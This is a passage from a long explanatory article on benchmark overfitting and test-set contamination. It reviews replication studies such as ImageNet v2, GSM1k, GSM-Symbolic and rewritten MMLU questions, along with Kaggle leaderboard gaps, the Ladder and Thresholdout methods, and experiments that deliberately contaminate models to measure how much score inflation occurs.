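where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the accuracies should lie on a line with a slope of 1 once the inverse of Φ has been applied to them. Between the best and worst CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table, the slope on that scale is almost exactly 1. The newer classifier kept its whole advantage but didn't add to it. That is still evidence against overfitting, which should have reduced the advantage.

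Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the test set might have inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. To rule that out, they would probably need a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first, but they knew of no such set for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

### Luck in choosing the photographs

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder. They made two more ImageNet tests from the same pool, and the results showed how much the choice of photographs matters. When they used the photographs that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they required only that at least 70% of workers had selected each photograph, it was 3 points lower. On the main new test, which was supposed to match the original, it was 12 points lower.

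*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses an analogy to explain why the matching failed. One pile of coins is fair, and another is rigged to always land heads. To match the piles, someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair ones that landed heads every time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but in future they will land heads only half the time. This is regression to the mean, which also affected the Chicago classes chosen for their large gains.

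Recht and colleagues had estimated selection frequencies from as few as ten workers per photograph. ImageNet's creators had already removed most unclear photographs, but the new pool from Flickr still contained many. If nine out of ten workers selected a Flickr photograph, that result was more likely to be high by chance than the same result for an ImageNet photograph. Choosing Flickr photographs whose results matched ImageNet's therefore produced a set that was less clear than ImageNet's.

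Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which *n* workers judge each photograph and the numbers α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. After matching, the new set is a mixture of photographs like ImageNet's and photographs like those in the unfiltered pool. The unfiltered share is

(α + β) / (n + α + β).

If α and β are both 2, this share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

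They then collected new judgements of each photograph from forty workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, although Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher frequency for the new ones. In another check, they repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements per photograph. The fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the judgements was causing the fall.

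Finally, they estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been if the two sets had really matched:

| Correction | Remaining fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting the new photographs by the forty workers' judgements | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard adjustment for the remaining noise | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points (±1.5) |

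By the last estimate, a shift in difficulty accounted for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The correction also reduced the slope for ImageNet to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Better classifiers now gained about as much on the new test as on the old one, rather than more, so there was still no sign that selection had inflated their lead.

The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting, but also more of the difficulty shift. For example, workers' standards may have changed over the years, and only the original photographs have had to meet both the old standards and the new ones.

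This correction applies only to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images as on the old, so if the new images are harder, they are apparently harder only for classifiers.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, provides a cleaner test. It randomly splits each contest's test items into a public part and a private part. Entrants submit answers to all the items but see only their public scores until the contest ends, when the private scores decide the winner. Neither part should be harder than the other except by chance, so the gap between the two scores directly estimates how inflated the public scores are, as it did with CoinRun's generated levels.

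*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. In most of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap was within 2 percentage points of zero. The average gaps were about as likely to be negative as positive.

Five contests had larger gaps, but the researchers found problems with all of them. One had not split its items properly at random. In three others, the public or private part had about 200 items or fewer. In the last, all the data came from only seven people.

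Entrants with the highest public scores had the most opportunity to overfit, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% of entries. In one contest with more than 24,000 entries, this group's public scores were about 1 point too high. Across the most popular contests, gaps were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the top entries. But when a test has hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny gap is hard to explain by chance. The researchers concluded that overfitting had done little harm, and suggested 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

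Overfitting to public scores can still affect who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in which the team with the highest public score finished eighth. The team said it had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise that score. The top ten were close together, so a team with a slightly inflated public score could drop several places in the final ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, compares the agents with the private rankings because some entries had overfitted to the public ones.

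### Giving away less with each score

An organiser can limit what entrants learn from their scores instead of replacing the test items. Kaggle restricts how often entrants can submit, but it reports scores so precisely that the random-guessing trick still works. Blum and Hardt propose a rule called the Ladder, under which entrants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, they see their previous best again.

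In this invented example, the score is the percentage of wrong answers, so lower is better. The margin is 1 percentage point, and the organiser rounds each new score to the nearest point.

| Entry | Actual errors | Needed for a new score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | Any result | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 23.1% | Below 18% | 19% |
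| 5 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 17.6% | Below 18% | 18% |

The entrant gets the same response to entries 4 and 5, although entry 5 was better than entry 3 and entry 4 was much worse. She therefore can't collect slightly lucky entries and combine them. Each new score is at least a point lower than the last, so she can receive only about 100 new scores, however many entries she submits.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the best score shown will very probably be close to the true performance of the best entry. For *k* entries and *n* test items, the error is at most on the order of

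(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-guessing trick produces an error on the order of √(k/n). If an entrant submits a hundred times as often, that error grows tenfold, while the Ladder's error limit hardly changes.

A good margin is hard to choose before a contest starts, so another version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data, using a statistical test of whether the new entry is really better. On 1,785 entries to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, this version produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. That suggests the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but there was hardly any overfitting for it to prevent. In a simulated attack with random guesses, it kept the error within the range expected from chance, while Kaggle's method gave a score that was much too good.

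The Ladder may also help explain why reusing ImageNet did so little damage. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers in effect follow the same rule when they check only whether a new version clearly beats the previous best. Recht and colleagues suggest this too, but say that the classifiers may have been so similar that choosing the best scorer gained little from luck. Their results don't favour either explanation.

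*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when there are few test items. An entrant could also get more information by opening several accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method, Thresholdout, for checking many ideas against the same holdout. The program compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the researcher already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. For example, it might return 91.0% for a classifier with 91.0% accuracy in training and 90.6% on the holdout, but 88.3% for one with 95% and 88%. The program stops answering after a fixed number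 of large differences, but a researcher can make an enormous number of checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

Neither method can detect a shortcut that works throughout the test, like running to the right on ordinary CoinRun levels.

### What saturation shows

Keeping a test private may not make it last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level that models have reached on it. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

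But only four of the benchmarks were private, so the researchers could easily have missed a large difference. They also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one point in time, not how quickly it saturated. Their results therefore can't establish that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

The measure itself is debatable. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*, then calculate

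saturation = exp(−R²).

But they calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items, because otherwise the largest tests would hardly ever count as saturated. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%. The usual standard error of that gap is about 0.44 points, so the 2-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their adjustment treats the test as having 100 items, which raises the standard error to 4.4 points and gives a saturation of 0.82, which they class as high. When they used the full number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

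Even a sound measure of saturation would not show whether models have overfitted. Scores may bunch together because the models have mastered the task, because they have all overfitted, or because the test has too few items to separate them. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can reflect real mastery. A private test will also saturate if models become good enough at what it measures. Overfitting can occur without saturation, for example when one model has seen the answers and scores far above the rest.

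CIFAR-10 was close to saturation when Recht and colleagues replaced its test images. The best classifier led the sixth-best by only 1.3 points on the old images but by 2.5 points on the new ones. The old test had become too easy to separate them well. New images were needed to show that the lead was real, just as evaluators of language models have had to write new mathematics problems to find out whether high scores on the old ones were genuine.

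## Rewritten versions of public question sets for language models

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 short mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (624). The problems need only basic arithmetic, but most take several steps, so developers used the 1,319 test problems to show how well their language models could reason. By June 2024, the best models answered more than 95% of them correctly.

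The problems and their worked solutions were public, so a model might have scored well from memory. In 2024 one research team had people write new problems of the same kind, and another changed the names and numbers in the old ones.

### New problems of matched difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) explains how the data company Scale AI made the new problems, called GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues took the idea from Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test and faced the same difficulty in making new items exactly as hard as the old ones.

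People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new one that took the same number. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and Scale discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. The remaining answers still tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers discarded another 170 problems to make the two sets more alike.

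Three checks tested how closely the new problems matched GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

These people and old models are the reference group that Recht and colleagues lacked. The old models provide little evidence about difficulty, because they were too weak to lose many points on a harder test. The human results suggest that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier than GSM8k, though a sample of fourteen people is too small to rule out a small difference in either direction.

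The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse. A consistent drop across a family of models is better evidence of inflated scores than a drop in one model, which could be luck.

The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap, and some of Anthropic's did slightly better on GSM1k. The developers of the strongest models may have been more careful to keep test problems out of the training text, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not the old ones were in that text. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap,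 and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training text for its strongest model alone. If that explanation is right, a small gap doesn't mean that the test was absent from a model's training text.

A model with a gap between its two scores may still be able to do the mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

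### The weak link with memorisation

If leaked problems caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should also find the text of GSM8K most familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what came before, and usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

for each test problem, where the x's are the successive pieces of text and *c* is the number of characters. They averaged this over the test problems and compared it with each model's gap. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the models in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. That is too high to put down to chance (p = 0.03), but familiarity leaves most of the variation in the gaps unexplained.

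Some models were exceptions. Familiarity with GSM8K was lowest of all in the base version of one Mistral model and highest in the version trained to follow instructions, yet the two had similar gaps. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but no especially high familiarity with the text. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught it the right chains of reasoning without showing it the problems. The Llemma models had high familiarity but almost no gap, and their developers had reported finding a few GSM8K problems in the training text.

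Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either would inflate the score even without a leak. Evaluators can use new problems to detect this inflation as well as memorised answers, but not to determine which occurred.

### Templates with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a shallower change that is much cheaper to repeat. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. One of the problems is about the price of a phone call, and a template for it could look like this:

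*A call from a {place} costs ${p} a minute. After {t} minutes, the price drops to ${q} a minute. How much does a call of {n} minutes cost?*

Conditions: q < p and t < n

Answer: p × t + q × (n − t)

If a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, a 60-minute call costs $31. If the first 20 minutes cost $0.80 each and the rest cost $0.50 each, a 70-minute call costs $41. A model that has memorised "31" gets the second problem wrong, but one that has memorised the method gets it right. The templates test whether a model can repeat a known solution with new numbers, while GSM1k also tests whether it can find the solution to a new problem.

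The researchers also made problems harder by adding clauses. In one version, the price of the call drops again after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a discount. In a set called GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
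|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test problems had leaked into the training text. They also drew the much broader conclusion that language models don't reason logically but try to reproduce steps from their training.

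The two extra clauses provide little evidence about leaks, because a longer problem is harder for everybody and the study had no reference group for measuring how much harder.

### Chance and larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact and tested whether its 50 scores on the variants differed from it. For most models they did. But a score on 100 problems is itself uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% has a standard error of

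√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. With that alone taken into account, the interval around its 5.9-point fall runs from just below zero to about 12 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, criticised the study's statistics and used it as an example of how to do such an analysis. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, they wanted a test that treats both sets of scores as uncertain.

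Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that the falls are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but don't think extensive testing adds much to their main argument.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasises how much scores varied between its 50 sets of variants. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the paper argues that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this. But anyone who gets about 82% of problems right, as Phi-3.5-mini did, will do better on some sets of 100 than on others. If each problem were an independent draw, the standard deviation between sets would be about 3.8 points. The actual figure was 3.4, so chance is enough to explain the variation.

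The fact that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals is also weaker evidence than it seems. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so their results are not independent. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, most models would lose points on the rewritten versions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models. They used a statistical model that allows some problems to be harder than others:

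log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × variant + u(template),

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer and *variant* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The term *u* is the difficulty that an original shares with its 50 variants, and *b* is the effect of the change. To find the margin of error, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times with templates drawn at random from the 100.

The effect was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Each model was tested separately at the 5% level, so about one false positive would be expected even if the change had no effect on any of them. The other 12 models may also have been affected, because small drops can go undetected with only 100 templates.

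They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem with the numbers 12, 4 and 9 gets 2.6, and one with 120, 14 and 95 gets 5.2. Once they allowed for the larger numbers, the effect of the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models, so part of the score gap was a difficulty shift.

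Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They checked that two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, and that most answers had fewer than five digits. They also noted that scores fell steeply when they added clauses, even though the clauses didn't make the answers longer. This is a reasonable defence of the results on longer problems, but it doesn't remove the shift in the plain variants. Scale AI's team had discarded 170 finished problems to avoid this kind of shift.

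Długosz and colleagues then changed how models had to answer. When the models wrote a short program and let a computer do the sums, the size of the numbers no longer affected their results. Phi-2 stopped doing worse on the variants, so its earlier errors were probably arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did worse only when the prompt used the standard worked examples in their usual wording. Larger numbers did not explain this drop, and the researchers could attribute it only to a reliance on learned patterns. They make that claim about 2 of the 20 models, all of them small and none recent, while Mirzadeh and colleagues had made it about language models in general.

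### The undersized kiwis

The irrelevant statements lowered scores the most and attracted the most attention. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Adding the small kiwis tests whether a model can decide which facts matter, which is a different skill from choosing and carrying out the right sums. It doesn't test memorisation, because the researchers had already changed the numbers, which made a memorised answer useless. The further fall in scores also depends on how the model interprets the question. People normally mention things for a reason, so a pupil might suppose that the small kiwis shouldn't be counted.

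Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence against this charitable reading. They showed models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant statement, which should have made the convention clear. Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Some of the other statements are also less ambiguous. One problem gives the prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

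*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test from March 2026. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the experimenters used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 problems with irrelevant statements. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check whether the statements were truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. For example, GPT-5.5 accepted a discount for buying more items than the customer wanted, but rejected as ambiguous the same item's price last month.

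On the unfiltered problems, scores fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o's result matters most because the same model lost over 30 points in 2024. Progress since then can't explain the difference, so it must be due to the choice of statements.

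The filter may have made the test too easy, though, because a language model decided which statements were ambiguous and may have rejected the ones most likely to mislead a language model. A second model, used as a check, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, so the two often disagreed, but the falls in score were still indistinguishable from zero. Having people solve the same problems would better show which statements are fair.

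The 2024 scores are now out of date. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats school mathematics with new names and numbers as a saturated test, which shows that current models are reliable at elementary arithmetic but does not measure harder reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, because they expected such problems to be too easy by then to distinguish between new models.

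### Paraphrases and indirect references on MMLU

Changing the numbers doesn't work for questions about history or law. MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, consists largely of questions like these. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 of its questions in two ways: as a paraphrase, and as an indirect version that described the people or things in the question instead of naming them. For instance, an indirect question about the Treaty of Versailles might refer to the treaty that Germany signed in the Hall of Mirrors in 1919.

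The six models they tested, most of them from 2024, averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. A good paraphrase requires the same knowledge as the original, but an indirect version also requires the model to work out which treaty the question means. Part of the fall in scores on the indirect versions is therefore due to harder questions, and nobody can say how much without new, unpublished questions in both forms.

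GPT-4o was also tested on the paraphrases it had written, and it scored 9 points higher on them than on the originals. Any paraphrase that accidentally changed a question's meaning would lower the other models' scores. This is a particular risk in law, where a small change of wording can change the answer.

The published averages are also inconsistent. The fall on indirect versions is 7.0 points when averaged over models but 11.5 when averaged over subjects, although both averages should cover the same answers. The mismatch is in the scores on the original questions. Almost every model's score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, but the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the originals do not. If the subject averages are right, these two models averaged about 69% on the originals instead of 56%, and the apparent lack of a drop in GPT-4o's score after rewording may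 be a mistake.

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that the falls reflect contamination, because accuracy fell most in law and ethics (by 20 points each) and they had found many questions from related subjects online. But the subjects they found online don't match the ones they reworded. The reworded ethics questions came from MMLU's Moral Scenarios section, while the high contamination rate they cite is for Philosophy, where they found six out of nine questions. For law, they cite the rate for Accounting. One model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, so we can't conclude anything from its small fall. The study is reasonable evidence that rewording can lower MMLU scores, but poor evidence that memorisation is the reason.

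### "None of the other answers"

Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in medical questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that has only learned to pick a familiar phrase will no longer find that phrase among the options.

The new item asks for a somewhat different skill. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a candidate needs only to find one option more convincing than the rest. Here she has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. If she correctly rejects each of three wrong options 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will reject all three only

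0.95³ ≈ 0.86,

or 86% of the time. She could have done better than that on the original simply by recognising the right treatment when she saw it.

Medical questions also often ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis. When the best option is removed, the second best may be defensible, so a doctor has to check that "none" is right. Memorisation can still help, because a candidate who remembers that the answer was vitamin C can see that it is missing and choose "none".

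A lower score could therefore come from a memorised phrase, incomplete medical knowledge or a reluctance to choose "none". New, private questions in both formats, like Opoku and Banahene's reference items, would help to separate memorisation from the other two causes.

### Questions without nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis altered questions so severely that many no longer had a proper answer. The questions test natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither.

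Suppose the premise is "The museum opens at nine every day except Monday" and the hypothesis is "The museum never closes on Monday". Without nouns, they become "The opens at nine every except" and "The never closes on". A person couldn't sensibly judge that pair, but a model that has learned to associate "never" with contradictions might still give the right answer.

The altered item does not ask for the same skill, and it isn't meant to. Pfungst took away the cue and found that Clever Hans could no longer answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take away what a competent reader needs, so a score that stays high is the suspicious result. They measure how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

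R = 100 × (altered score − chance) / (original score − chance).

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 67% has an R of about 59.

On MNLI, an old and widely copied set of such items, eight of the nine systems tested kept 36% to 72% of their advantage without nouns. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool models, the same eight kept only 14% to 29%. The ninth, Grok 4.7, was the only one that reasoned before answering, and it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

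Removing words can also distort the measurement. When nouns were removed from the questions, some models gave the same answer to almost every one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seemed to keep only 22% of its advantage on MNLI, but the figure was 49% after the researchers corrected for its preference for one answer.

The models might have recognised MNLI items even with words missing. To test this, the researchers searched a public collection of the OLMo models' training text for the items' premises. If memory helped, performance should have dropped less on items whose premises appeared there. The researchers found a clear difference in 7 of 80 comparisons, some in each direction.

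They also blanked out a word in each item and asked a model to restore it. The model often copied the word from the other sentence. When they blanked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, its success rate on two-sentence items fell from 43–70% to 23–35%. Reddy M and Karmakar had used a similar test on MMLU as part of a check that classed 72.5% of the questions as contaminated. They compared the models' success with random guesses from a whole vocabulary. A fluent reader can often fill a gap from context, so this comparison may greatly overstate how common memorisation is.

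The best evidence comes from new test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 as premises. Two language models that they did not test wrote the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and others with instructions to avoid MNLI's known cues. Volunteers checked the answers.

| What the researchers removed | Advantage kept on MNLI-style items | Advantage kept on items without the cues |
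|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed, although they could not have memorised any of those items. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never". The seven models tested on this version did relatively worse on the MNLI-style items, as expected if they had been relying on those words.

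With every word in place, the models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items without cues, so they could do well without the shortcut. A high MNLI score could therefore come from understanding the sentences, from noticing how the dataset's writers phrased contradictions, or from both.

This has limits, since most of the new items were checked by only one volunteer each and the hypotheses without cues were longer. On MNLI itself, the four models run through a cloud service showed little or no sign of relying on these cues. Their training text is unknown, so they may have memorised some of MNLI. Even with the public collection, the search could find only exact copies and would have missed paraphrased ones.

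## Models known to have trained on the test questions

Microsoft's Phi models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but researchers could only infer why, because outsiders don't know exactly what text the models were trained on. Other researchers have avoided this problem by deliberately training models on test questions. They can then compare each model with a version that hasn't seen the questions, and directly measure both how much the tests differ in difficulty and how much seeing the questions inflated the score.

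Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, used this approach to compare 20 ways of altering test questions. Altering an old test is attractive because writing a new one is expensive. The paper notes that the 448 questions of GPQA, a set of hard science questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000, or nearly $270 each. A language model can rewrite an existing question for very little money.

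### Ten models before and after a leak

The researchers needed models that had not already seen the tests, so they screened 14 candidates with three detection methods. The first looks at the words in a question that the model rates as least likely. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few words with very low probability, so if a question has none, the model has probably trained on it. The second compares the published order of the questions with shuffled orders, because a model that trained on the test file may assign the published order a higher probability. The third hides one of the wrong answer options and asks the model to supply it. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing which wrong answers the examiner invented, so a model that supplies the missing option has probably seen the question before.

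Four models failed at least one of these checks on at least one test. The ten that passed had between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters and came from several developers, including Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft.

Passing a contamination check doesn't prove that a model was clean. Sun and colleagues treated a p-value below 0.05 in the check on question order as a sign of contamination, and one of the Phi models passed on MMLU with a value of exactly 0.050. With 14 models and four tests, chance should have produced about three values below 0.05, but there was only one. The check may therefore not have been detecting much. If a supposedly clean model had memorised some of the original questions, the variants would look less faithful to the originals than they were.

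Four of the five tests were MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The fifth, RepliQA, needed no screening because it asks about invented people and places, and its creators released it in December 2024, too late for any of these models to have trained on it.

The researchers then trained each model on each test in two ways. For mild contamination, which imitates carelessness, they mixed three copies of the test with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained the model on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, which imitates cheating, they trained the model three times on the test alone. The model saw each question three times in both cases.

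Mild contamination raised accuracy on MMLU by 6.9 points on average, but the gains ranged from 2.3 to 15.6 points. On RepliQA, one 34-billion-parameter model gained 83 points.

### Fidelity and resistance

Some earlier studies counted an alteration as successful if it lowered a contaminated model's accuracy, but a harder test would also lower accuracy, as the difficulty shift shows. Others checked whether the contaminated model's accuracy on the variants matched the clean model's accuracy on the originals. Sun and colleagues object that two models can get equal scores by answering different questions correctly.

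They therefore compare results question by question. They record a model's results as a list of 1s for correct answers and 0s for wrong ones, and define the distance between two lists as

H(x, y) = (number of questions on which x and y differ) / (number of questions).

They use this distance to define two measures:

Fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on originals, clean model on variants)

Resistance = 1 − H(clean model on variants, contaminated model on variants).

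An alteration has high fidelity if a clean model gets the same questions right before and after it. It has high resistance if training on the original questions makes no difference to a model's results on the variants. Here is an invented test with five questions:

| Model and version of the test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean model, variants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
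| Contaminated model, variants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The clean model answers question 3 correctly only in the original and question 4 correctly only in the variant. Its accuracy is 60% on both versions, so comparing accuracy alone would miss these changes. Fidelity counts both, so it is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The contaminated model's results on the variants differ from the clean model's only on question 5, so resistance is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

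Scoring well on either fidelity or resistance alone is easy. An unaltered test has a fidelity of exactly 1, and replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance.

Fidelity is harder to interpret than its definition suggests, because two sets of results will partly agree by luck. If a model scores *a* on one test and *b* on an unrelated one, and someone pairs up the questions at random, the expected agreement is

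ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A model that scores 65% on two unrelated tests would have a fidelity of about 0.55 by chance, and one that scores 95% on both would have a fidelity of about 0.91. Very low scores also raise fidelity. Translating RepliQA into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.96 because the clean models knew almost nothing about the invented people and places, so they failed nearly every question in both languages.

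### A small gain in resistance at a high price

Sixteen of the alterations were meant to preserve a question's meaning, such as adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms, translating the question and shuffling the answer options. The heaviest of these, called MPA, combined six changes, including a new introductory scenario, reworded options and extra wrong answers. The other four alterations replaced the question with a new, related one. GPT-4o produced all the variants.

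The table shows some of the results on MMLU, averaged over the ten models.

| Alteration | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Shuffled answer options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
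| New question in the same style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question testing recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| New question applying the idea | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| New question analysing the idea | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

When the questions were left unaltered, mild contamination changed whether the answer was right on 11.8% of them. Since accuracy rose by 6.9 points, about 9.4% of the answers must have gone from wrong to right and about 2.4% from right to wrong. MPA lowered the 11.8% only to 9.9%, and it changed the clean models' results on 31.4% of questions. An evaluator who used it would change far more results than the leak had, and would still leave most of the leak's effect in place.

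Minor edits such as replacing words with synonyms kept fidelity high but did almost nothing to counter contamination. None of the 16 rewordings was significantly more resistant than the unaltered test on every benchmark where it could be used. MPA was significantly more resistant on some benchmarks, including MMLU, but the researchers ran 144 such comparisons at the 5% level, so about seven would have looked successful even if no alteration worked.

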